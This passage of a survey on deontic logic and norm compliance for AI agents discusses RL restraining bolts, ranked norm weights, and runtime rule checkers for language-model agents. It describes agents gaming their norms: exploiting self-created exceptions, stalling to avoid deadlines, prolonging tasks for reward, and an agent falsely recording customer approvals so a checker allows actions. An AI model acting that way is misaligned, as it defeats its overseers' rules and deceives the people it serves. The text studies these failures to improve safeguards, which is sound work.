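If an agent's obligations are whatever its best policy brings about, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground. Under its best policy, the drone almost always flies over the playground, so in this logic it *ought* to see to it that it probably does. As in Thomason's logic, incidental effects become obligatory too, so if the quickest route passes a bakery, the drone ought to pass the bakery.

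The definition also makes it hard to describe a breach, because an agent that always follows its best policy can't break an obligation in this logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test a contrary-to-duty obligation by giving the drone a large reward at the checkpoint, so that it ought to have at least a 70% chance of getting there next. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to where it started, and the program confirms this second obligation. But a drone that aimed for the checkpoint and was blown off course hasn't broken the first obligation, since it took the action with a 70% chance of success.

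Makarova and Abbas respond by distinguishing two rewards. The explicit reward describes the mission, such as reaching the hospital quickly. They assume that a second, implicit reward underlies the obligation, so that meeting the obligation means acting optimally for that reward. They never write the implicit reward down, and they point out that it may be impossible to express as rewards for single steps. For some requirements in linear temporal logic, no such step-by-step reward makes every optimal policy satisfy the requirement, and they suspect the same is true of the probabilistic formulas they use.

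One would then have to assign values to whole histories. The obvious way to do this is to give high values to the histories that meet the obligation, but the logic was supposed to derive the obligation from the values. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity.

The argument seems decisive against inferring a drone's duties from the reward for its mission. Designers who have decided on other grounds what the drone ought to do can still use the checking algorithm to find out whether their reward leads to that behaviour.

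### Penalties for violations

Another approach is to write the norms separately and make the agent respond to them. In an early example, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori (2022) presented a normative supervisor that corrects the agent's choice of action to comply with the norms. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead penalise violations during training, so that the agent learns to avoid them.

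The name comes from a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues had used it for a method that rewards an agent whenever it satisfies a temporal formula. This works badly for conditional norms, because an agent complies with "if you borrow a book, return it" as long as it never borrows one. An agent that gets a reward for complying can prolong its task just to keep collecting the reward. Normative restraining bolts avoid this by using formulas that describe violations:

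- *If q, do p at once:* F(q ∧ ¬p)
- *After q, keep p true until d:* F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p))
- *After q, do p before d:* F(q ∧ (¬p U d))

Mara violates her promise if F(promise ∧ (¬deliver U six)) becomes true. A small automaton, much like a monitor, tracks each formula, and its current state becomes part of the agent's state. This gives the agent the memory that the drone lacked. When a violation occurs, the agent receives a penalty and the automaton resets so that it can detect another. For a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to the state just before the violation, so each further step of non-compliance brings another penalty. An exception gets a positive reward that cancels the penalty.

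The designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. If a penalty is too small, the agent breaks the norm whenever doing so increases its total reward. If two norms conflict, the sizes of their penalties also determine which one the agent breaks.

### Ranked norms and computed weights

A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, showed how to compute the penalties using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The designer ranks the norms, and each norm becomes a separate objective. The aim is to find the policies with the fewest violations of the top norm, then choose those among them with the fewest violations of the second, and so on.

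The program first finds every policy that is optimal for some combination of penalties, or weights, and identifies the one that respects the ranking. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest weights that make this policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these weights respects the ranking. Such a policy always exists if the norms are strictly ranked. Without a ranking, a policy that minimises violations of every norm is guaranteed to exist only if each state has an action that is best for all the norms.

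The guarantee is weaker than "as few violations as possible", because the method discounts future violations just as it discounts rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation seven steps from now counts as only 0.48 of a violation now, so the agent would prefer two violations then to one now. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, which an agent with limited training may not have found.

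In the case studies, a merchant gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. Bandits attack anyone who enters a dangerous area.

| Norms | Weights | What the merchant learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market by sundown (first priority); stay out of dangerous areas (second) | 15.5 and 57.5 | crosses the one dangerous area it can't avoid, but not a second, though that route has more resources |
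| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over your goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | hands over its goods in the first area and avoids the second |
| Don't cut wood; from step 15, you may cut some if you have none | 88.1 and −88.1 | passes the first tree, cuts wood at the second, then obeys the ban again |

In the first case, the norm with the lower priority has the larger weight. A norm's weight has to exceed what the agent could gain by breaking it, so the weight doesn't measure the norm's importance. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. In the second case, the experimenters had to force the merchant to move towards the market.

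Computing the two weights in the first case took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with a memory limit of 256 gigabytes. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

### Changing the norms after training

With the original restraining bolts, the agent had to be retrained whenever the norms changed. The ordered version keeps separate value estimates for each norm, so the program can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero and reinstate it later. It may have to recalculate the weights, but it doesn't have to repeat the computationally intensive search through policies. This works only for norms that the agent has already trained on, so an unforeseen law still requires new training.

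Even for familiar norms, the switch doesn't always give the right behaviour, because the remaining estimates are based on the agent continuing to follow its old policy. Suppose a robot has learned not to walk on a lawn two squares wide, and the ban is lifted. The old estimates for stepping onto the first square are based on the robot then turning back, since crossing the second square used to bring another penalty. Stepping onto the lawn therefore looks like a waste of time, and the robot keeps walking round it. The merchant's permission to cut wood hardly tests this problem, since breaking that ban takes only one action.

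The agent also can't plan for a foreseeable change. At step 14, it chooses as if the ban on cutting wood will last forever, even if cutting becomes legal one step later. Adding the date of the change to the state would fix this, but the agent would then have to train with that date.

### Neural networks and looser rankings

Storing a separate value for every action in every state is impractical for large problems. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore combined normative restraining bolts with neural networks that estimate the values or choose the actions, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They tested the agents in a small version of the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can earn extra points by eating ghosts.

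The new method also gives up strict rankings of norms. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because any trip carries more risk than staying parked and no amount of usefulness can compensate for it. The method instead scores each policy by adding up its compliance with each norm and its success at the task. In the main experiments, each rank counts ten times as much as the one below, so a large improvement in compliance with a lower norm can justify a small deterioration in compliance with a higher one.

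This lets the car leave the garage, but someone has to choose the number ten. An alternative is a threshold like the drone's, which would be easier to explain to people at risk from the car. They could at least be told the highest collision risk the designers accept, whereas under the new score that risk depends on how much the car gains elsewhere.

One norm in the game, "vegan", forbids eating ghosts. Another, "hungry", requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. If an agent has both norms and "hungry" ranks higher, it should eat exactly one ghost. The table compares two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

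| Norms and method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that violate "hungry" | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan, DQN | 0.009 | | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan and hungry, PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Vegan and hungry, DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

PPO handled the conflict well, but DQN failed badly. A third norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, and PPO agents almost always obeyed it. With the vegan norm alone, both methods led to fewer violations than the 0.02 to 0.04 per game that Neufeld and colleagues report for the older supervisor, even though the supervisor was tested in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid.

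Agents that learned from images of the screen could follow the simpler norms, but training failed when the "vegan" and "hungry" norms conflicted. Even these agents didn't have to recognise violations themselves, because the program signalled to the automata when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A robot in a street would have no such source of perfect information.

The search for weights is not guaranteed to find the best ones, and it takes a lot of computing time. For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of weights and trained five agents for each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core. At that rate, a single set of norms takes about 2,500 hours.

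The new version also combines all the penalties into one reward again, because standard deep reinforcement learning software doesn't support separate objectives. As a result, designers can no longer switch a norm off after training. At present, they must choose between norms that are easy to suspend in a small world and norms that an agent can follow in a larger one.

### Norm avoidance

In an earlier version of the game, Pac-Man was allowed to eat an orange ghost next to it, as self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so an agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts and then eat them in supposed self-defence. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. The agent creates the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, and then does what the norm would have forbidden. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted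 dogs so that they could go out for walks.

An agent can end an obligation without avoiding it. When Mara delivers the medicine, her neighbour gets what the promise was for. If he releases her instead, even at her request, he gives up something that was his to give up. But if Leo starts a fire in his building to get permission to leave quarantine, he defeats the purpose of the quarantine and misuses an exception meant for people in danger. In DeoTEL, the permission is as valid as if the fire had been an accident, because the rules depend only on whether there is an emergency, not on who caused it.

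Alcaraz's definition starts from an act that would normally break a norm but doesn't because an exception applies. It recognises two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control triggered the exception, and the agent couldn't reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while lawfully pursuing another goal, and had no lawful way to reach that goal without triggering it.

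The definition seems meant to count the act as avoidance if neither excuse applies, but as printed it does so if *either* one fails. The second excuse would then be useless, because the first already fails whenever the agent triggered the exception itself.

An agent that learns from rewards has no intentions to examine, so Alcaraz uses a test of responsibility. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. He proposes three remedies, each a strict order of priorities:

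1. The agent minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions for which it is responsible, and only then maximises its reward.
2. Before considering reward, it also tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to depart from the norms as little as possible even when an exception applies.
3. The third is like the second, but it excuses the agent if it triggered the exception on a lawful path to another goal.

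He designed six small test cases, which differ in who triggers the exception, whether there is a lawful alternative and whether the agent has a second goal. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. Under all three remedies, this speeding counts against the tram, so it should leave on time. In another, a car may drive on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road, but it could take a longer route. The first remedy allows the car onto the pavement because it didn't cause the obstacle, while the second requires it to take the longer route.

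The third remedy matters when the agent has a good reason for triggering the exception. In a further test, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared local supply. If it takes less to leave more for its neighbours, the second remedy forbids it to buy from the grid, but the third allows it. This seems fair, but the third remedy depends on the designer's list of goals. For example, if "own a dog" is on the list, adopting one during a lockdown never counts as avoidance.

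The test cases are deterministic, and the test of responsibility is much less plausible when outcomes are uncertain. A car that leaves its garage is more likely to meet an obstacle than one that stays parked, so by Alcaraz's definition it is responsible for the exception whenever an obstacle blocks its road. Even if the pavement is the only way left to reach its destination, driving on it still counts against the car under the first two remedies. The car can leave the garage, but it has to stop at the obstacle, although it did nothing to block the road. A better test would be whether the agent made the exception more likely than a reasonable way of doing its job would have.

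An agent can also escape a norm without using an exception, a case Alcaraz's definition doesn't cover. The DQN agents with the conflicting norms violated "hungry" in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. So in about half of their games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached a score of 100. Some of these games may have ended early because a ghost caught Pac-Man. But an agent could also learn to stop eating pellets, so that the score never reaches 100 and the deadline never comes. Adding a time limit to the norm would prevent this, because Pac-Man can't control the clock.

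## Obstacles to decisions in real time

A machine can meet an obligation only if it works out what the obligation requires in time to act. Recent experiments suggest that slow computation, though the most obvious obstacle, is not the most serious one.

### Computation

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. Three of these classes matter here.

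| Class | What a program may need in the worst case | Problem in this class |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | memory that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² | satisfiability for a fragment of DeoTEL |
| EXPSPACE | memory that grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ | satisfiability for full DeoTEL |
| 2-EXPTIME | time that grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ | satisfiability for temporal STIT |

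Satisfiability is the question of whether any course of events makes a set of formulas true. Soldà and colleagues prove the results for DeoTEL. Rong and Ding report the result for STIT, which other researchers proved for a version without an operator for what all the agents bring about together. Each problem is also complete for its class, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

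These results mostly concern work that people can do in advance. Someone drafting norms for a robot can test whether the robot could ever meet them all, and the test can run overnight with little harm. The results also describe worst cases, and many real sets of norms are much easier. The PSPACE fragment of DeoTEL excludes rules that make the present depend on the future and facts that support one another in a circle. Soldà and colleagues say the fragment still covers all the examples in their paper, including the quarantine norms.

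Monitoring takes much less computation at each step, because the monitor only updates a formula after each event. A robot that plans has to find a course of action that reaches its goal without breaking a norm, and the PSPACE fragment can express ordinary planning problems. The robot can plan before it sets off, but if it finds the road blocked, it has to plan again as the deadline approaches. It can save time by looking only a few steps ahead, but it may then miss a conflict further on.

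A robot can also learn what to do in advance, but for some goals no amount of training is sure to be enough. Suppose a robot must eventually get through one of two jammed doors. One never opens, while each push on the other has a tiny chance of opening it, so a robot that keeps pushing the second door is certain to get through eventually. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand practice pushes on each door will almost certainly leave both shut, and the robot won't know which one can open. Allowing more practice pushes doesn't solve the problem in general, because the chance could be smaller still. No fixed amount of training can therefore guarantee even a roughly optimal policy for every goal that temporal logic can express, which is why learning such goals is intractable in general.

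A deadline removes the difficulty in this case. If the robot has only a hundred pushes, it gets through even the better door only about once in ten thousand attempts, so choosing the wrong door makes almost no difference.

### Checking language-model agents

Several recent measurements of running time come from language-model agents. In these programs, a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a function that issues refunds. A checker can examine each call before the tool runs.

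In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) wrote rules for LLM agents in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. They tested the rules on a customer-service benchmark with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. A written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. The median task took 1.96 seconds with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
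|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure included in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Temporal rules | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The temporal rules blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second model did, without also blocking most of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, the rules worked equally well, but written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. The results need some caution because two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the checker derives from. The benchmark also supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, so the test largely avoids the problem of translating ordinary language into formulas.

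In a replay of recorded runs from another benchmark, each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a laptop. More than 800 such checks would fit in 0.135 seconds, so most of the extra time probably comes from the model's responses to refusals. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 millimetres in 0.16 milliseconds and about 7 metres in the half second that a filter based on a language model adds to each call.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower method, in which a solver checks before each call whether any continuation could still comply with the rules. Xiao and colleagues avoid this satisfiability check by updating formulas, but their verdicts may come late as a result. With the language model Qwen3-32B, an average retail or airline task took 480 seconds with the solver and 333 seconds without it. Those figures don't separate the solver's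 time from the time the model spends generating alternatives to rejected calls.

In return, every agent with the checker complied with the formal rules in every test. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks, and GPT-5 did about as well. With the checker, both models also completed slightly more tasks within the rules.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to checking rules in customer service. Driving is more demanding, but simple checks would probably be fast enough there too. Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) is a system of rules triggered by events. For agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, it evaluated the conditions in about 1.1 milliseconds, while the agents' runs lasted 9.82 seconds on average.

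### Recognising the circumstances

A correct norm yields the wrong obligation if the machine is wrong about the facts. Suppose a care home has the norm "if a resident has fallen, alert a nurse", and a robot checks the rooms with a camera. The software recognises 95% of falls, and it reports a fall in 1% of the checks where nobody has fallen. A resident is on the floor in one check out of a thousand. In 100,000 checks, the robot can expect these results:

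| | Robot reports a fall | Robot reports no fall |
|---|---|---|
| Resident has fallen | 95 | 5 |
| Nobody has fallen | 999 | 98,901 |

The robot alerts a nurse 1,094 times, and in 999 of those cases nobody has fallen. It also fails to alert a nurse about five people who have fallen. A monitor that relies on the same camera reports full compliance, because the robot always does what the norm requires given the camera's output.

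When the camera reports a fall, the probability that someone has fallen is 95/1,094, or about 9%. If missing a fall is m times as bad as a needless alert, the robot should alert a nurse when the probability is above 1/(m + 1). At 9%, it should therefore alert a nurse if m is 99, which makes the threshold 1%, but not if m is 9, which makes it 10%.

The threshold depends on a value judgement, because nothing about the camera determines m. Designers who pick a round number make that judgement implicitly. For example, a robot that alerts nurses only when it is 95% sure someone has fallen treats a needless alert as 19 times as bad as leaving someone on the floor. The right value of m may also change over time, since nurses who have answered hundreds of needless alerts may start to respond more slowly.

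A second check often helps more than a better threshold. If the errors are independent, two reports of a fall raise the probability that someone has fallen to about 90%. However, requiring two reports means the robot misses nearly ten falls instead of five. The errors may also not be independent, since a dressing gown on the floor could look like a fallen person both times.

Monitors can at least report their uncertainty. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that helps organise medical evacuations in a war. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks acceptable on its own. But the notes on the cargo list mention ammunition, which an aircraft with that marking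 must not carry, while the cargo field still reads "cargo".

To find the violation, the monitor has to store the earlier steps and interpret the notes, which it could get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues therefore use four verdicts, two definite and two presumptive, so that a component with uncertain output can't produce a definite violation. In their simulations, the language model reached a forbidden state in most missions without the checks and in none with them. The checks added microseconds per event. Someone still has to decide how to handle presumptive verdicts, and the headline results come from a precautionary policy.

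Designers must also decide how to handle missing information. This system treats any statement about the position of something with no recorded location as false. A landing zone with no recorded location is therefore never "too close to a threat" and passes the safety rule. For a rule like this one, treating a missing location as a reason not to land would be safer.

### From words to formulas

Norms often use words such as "reasonable" and "urgent" for properties that no sensor can detect. A modeller can write "urgent" as an atomic sentence and leave a person or a classifier to decide when it is true. The formula is then precise, but recognising the circumstances is still difficult. Alternatively, an authority can replace the word with a number, for instance by defining a reasonable time to reply as two days. This makes the rule easy to check, but two days will be too long in some cases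 and too short in others.

Even the precise parts of a rule can be mistranslated into logic. One of the evacuation rules requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within an hour. In the formula printed by Kekatos and colleagues, the casualty report must be at most an hour old whenever an urgent mission is launched. This forbids late launches but doesn't require prompt ones. If the report is 61 minutes old, a program that blocks violations will keep the aircraft on the ground. An agent that never launches also complies with the formula. The rule should be formalized as an achievement obligation that remains in force after its deadline.

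Kamath and colleagues make a smaller mistake in their formula for the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks the account separately, a refund could go to somebody else's card and still count as compliant. The perfect compliance in their tests is therefore compliance with the formulas, which differ slightly from the policy.

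They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formulas from the policy. On ordinary retail tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, these formulas gave the same results as the handwritten ones, with 100% compliance and 42.11% of tasks completed. This is encouraging but a weak test of translation. The generated formulas did differ, mostly by adding unnecessary checks, and ordinary tasks may never reveal a missing rule that only a dishonest customer would try to break.

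Xiao and colleagues restrict the language model to filling in templates with a fixed vocabulary, then translate each formula back into English for a person to review. This seems to be the best current method, because a shop manager who can't read temporal logic could still notice that "an existing gift card" has become "any gift card".

Before a model can translate a rule, it has to recognise that a sentence states one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models rely on words such as "must" and "should" to do this. They asked models to classify 445 statements involving duties and 445 everyday statements that didn't, each with and without such a word. People and GPT-4o also rated statements from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

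| | Rating without the word | Rating with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Duties, people | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Duties, GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday statements, people | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| Everyday statements, GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 |

The words influenced people too, but they almost completely determined GPT-4o's ratings. In the yes-or-no version, the share of everyday statements that GPT-4o classified as obligations rose from 2% without the word to 98% with it. The six models with published figures averaged about 85% with the word, somewhat below the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract.

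Some of this effect probably comes from the wording of the question. The models had to say whether a sentence was "deontic", and "you should take an umbrella" arguably is, even though nobody has a duty to take one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models said yes for almost none of the everyday statements, with or without the word. Giving the models four worked examples and asking them to explain their reasoning also reduced the average error on everyday statements from 88% to 28%.

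For translating policies, the opposite mistake may matter more. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the statements involving duties when they lacked a word like "must". A policy that says "refunds go to the original payment method" states a rule without any such word, so a model with this bias could leave the rule out. The study's models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The bias also seems to affect classification more than reasoning. In 110 scenarios where someone couldn't meet an obligation, adding the words made no consistent difference to whether the models answered that the person still had to comply.

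### When no rule fits

However good the translation, a machine will meet cases that nobody foresaw. It can stop, ask a person, or choose the least bad violation.

Stopping works well when delay does little harm. An agent that refuses a refund can still issue it tomorrow. But a car that stops on a railway crossing makes things worse, and an evacuation agent that stops may leave someone to die. Stopping can also end a task that the machine could have completed lawfully. In the evacuation simulations, about one in five episodes with a refusal never reached a compliant outcome. In the healthcare part of Xiao and colleagues' test, the agent completed 83% of permitted tasks, down from 90%, because it didn't try again after a refusal.

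**Asking a person** brings in knowledge that the rules lack, but *AgentSpec* notes that the delay then depends on how long the user takes to respond. If an agent's run normally lasts about 10 seconds, a reply that takes 30 seconds makes it four times as long. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres while its passenger thinks for five seconds.

**Choosing the least bad violation** can be fast enough for a car if someone has already assigned weights to the norms. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that adjusts each action before the machine performs it. The filter minimises the sum of the squared change to the action and a weighted penalty for violations. The researchers say that it changes the action only as much as necessary to make it acceptable, but whether it does so depends on the weight given to the penalty.

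Suppose a car's planned speed is 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and w is the penalty for each km/h over the limit. The filter chooses the speed v between 50 and 60 that minimises (60 − v)² + w(v − 50). If w is 4, it chooses 58, and the car is still speeding. It chooses 50 only if w is at least 20. The designer has to supply the weights, and Batzorig and colleagues give only illustrative results.

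Weights help with unforeseen combinations of norms, such as a blocked lane next to a solid line, but not with considerations that no norm covers. For example, if no norm covers wet concrete, driving through it has no penalty, and the filter will leave a route across it unchanged, even though a person would see the problem immediately.

The best response depends on how much time there is and whether the machine can undo what it does. If it can wait safely, it should ask and wait for an answer. If waiting is risky, it can ask while doing whatever keeps the most options open, such as slowing down. The designers should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A car, for example, might pull over after ten seconds. Designers can choose such a fallback without foreseeing the case that triggers it. If there is no time to ask, the machine has to rely on its weights.

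### Who may change the norms

When a machine meets an unforeseen case, someone may want to suspend a norm or add a new one while it runs. This is technically easy if the norms are in a separate list instead of trained into the model. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* describes how a programmer can attach an atomic sentence to a norm as a switch, so that the norm stops applying if another rule makes the sentence true. But the switch doesn't restrict who can make the sentence true and so suspend the norm.

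Suppose a hospital robot must not enter patients' rooms at night. A nurse and a visitor both tell it to come in and help. The nurse can presumably permit one visit, but only the hospital's management can abolish the rule, and the visitor can do neither. These limits can be represented by a precondition on each change, as in Dong and Roy's logic of legal powers. But to check the precondition, the robot has to recognise who is speaking, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as it does with falls.

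Kekatos and colleagues have a rule with a narrow power of this kind. Before the agent does anything that would let a casualty's record reach a partner organisation, someone must have authorised the release. The authorisation covers only that record and that partner, and it expires after a fixed period. They also point out that in a coalition, the command that uses an agent may not have the authority to release the information, so it isn't enough to say that the operator decides.

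The agent shouldn't be able to record such permissions itself. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, some actions need the customer's approval, which the agent records with a tool called *action_confirmed*. If the model mistakes "maybe" for "yes", it can record an approval that the customer never gave, and the checker will then allow the action. An agent trained to maximise reward might even learn to record approvals whenever they are useful, which would be another way to avoid a norm. It would be safer for the customer to confirm by pressing a button that the agent can't operate.

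A new norm can also conflict with existing ones. Xiao and colleagues' program can search a library of rules for conflicts and list the smallest sets of rules that an agent can't satisfy together. It makes sense to run this check before a lasting change takes effect, but in an emergency there may be no time for it. The nurse should therefore be able to let the robot in for one night, while a permanent change to the rule should require both the check and the management's approval.
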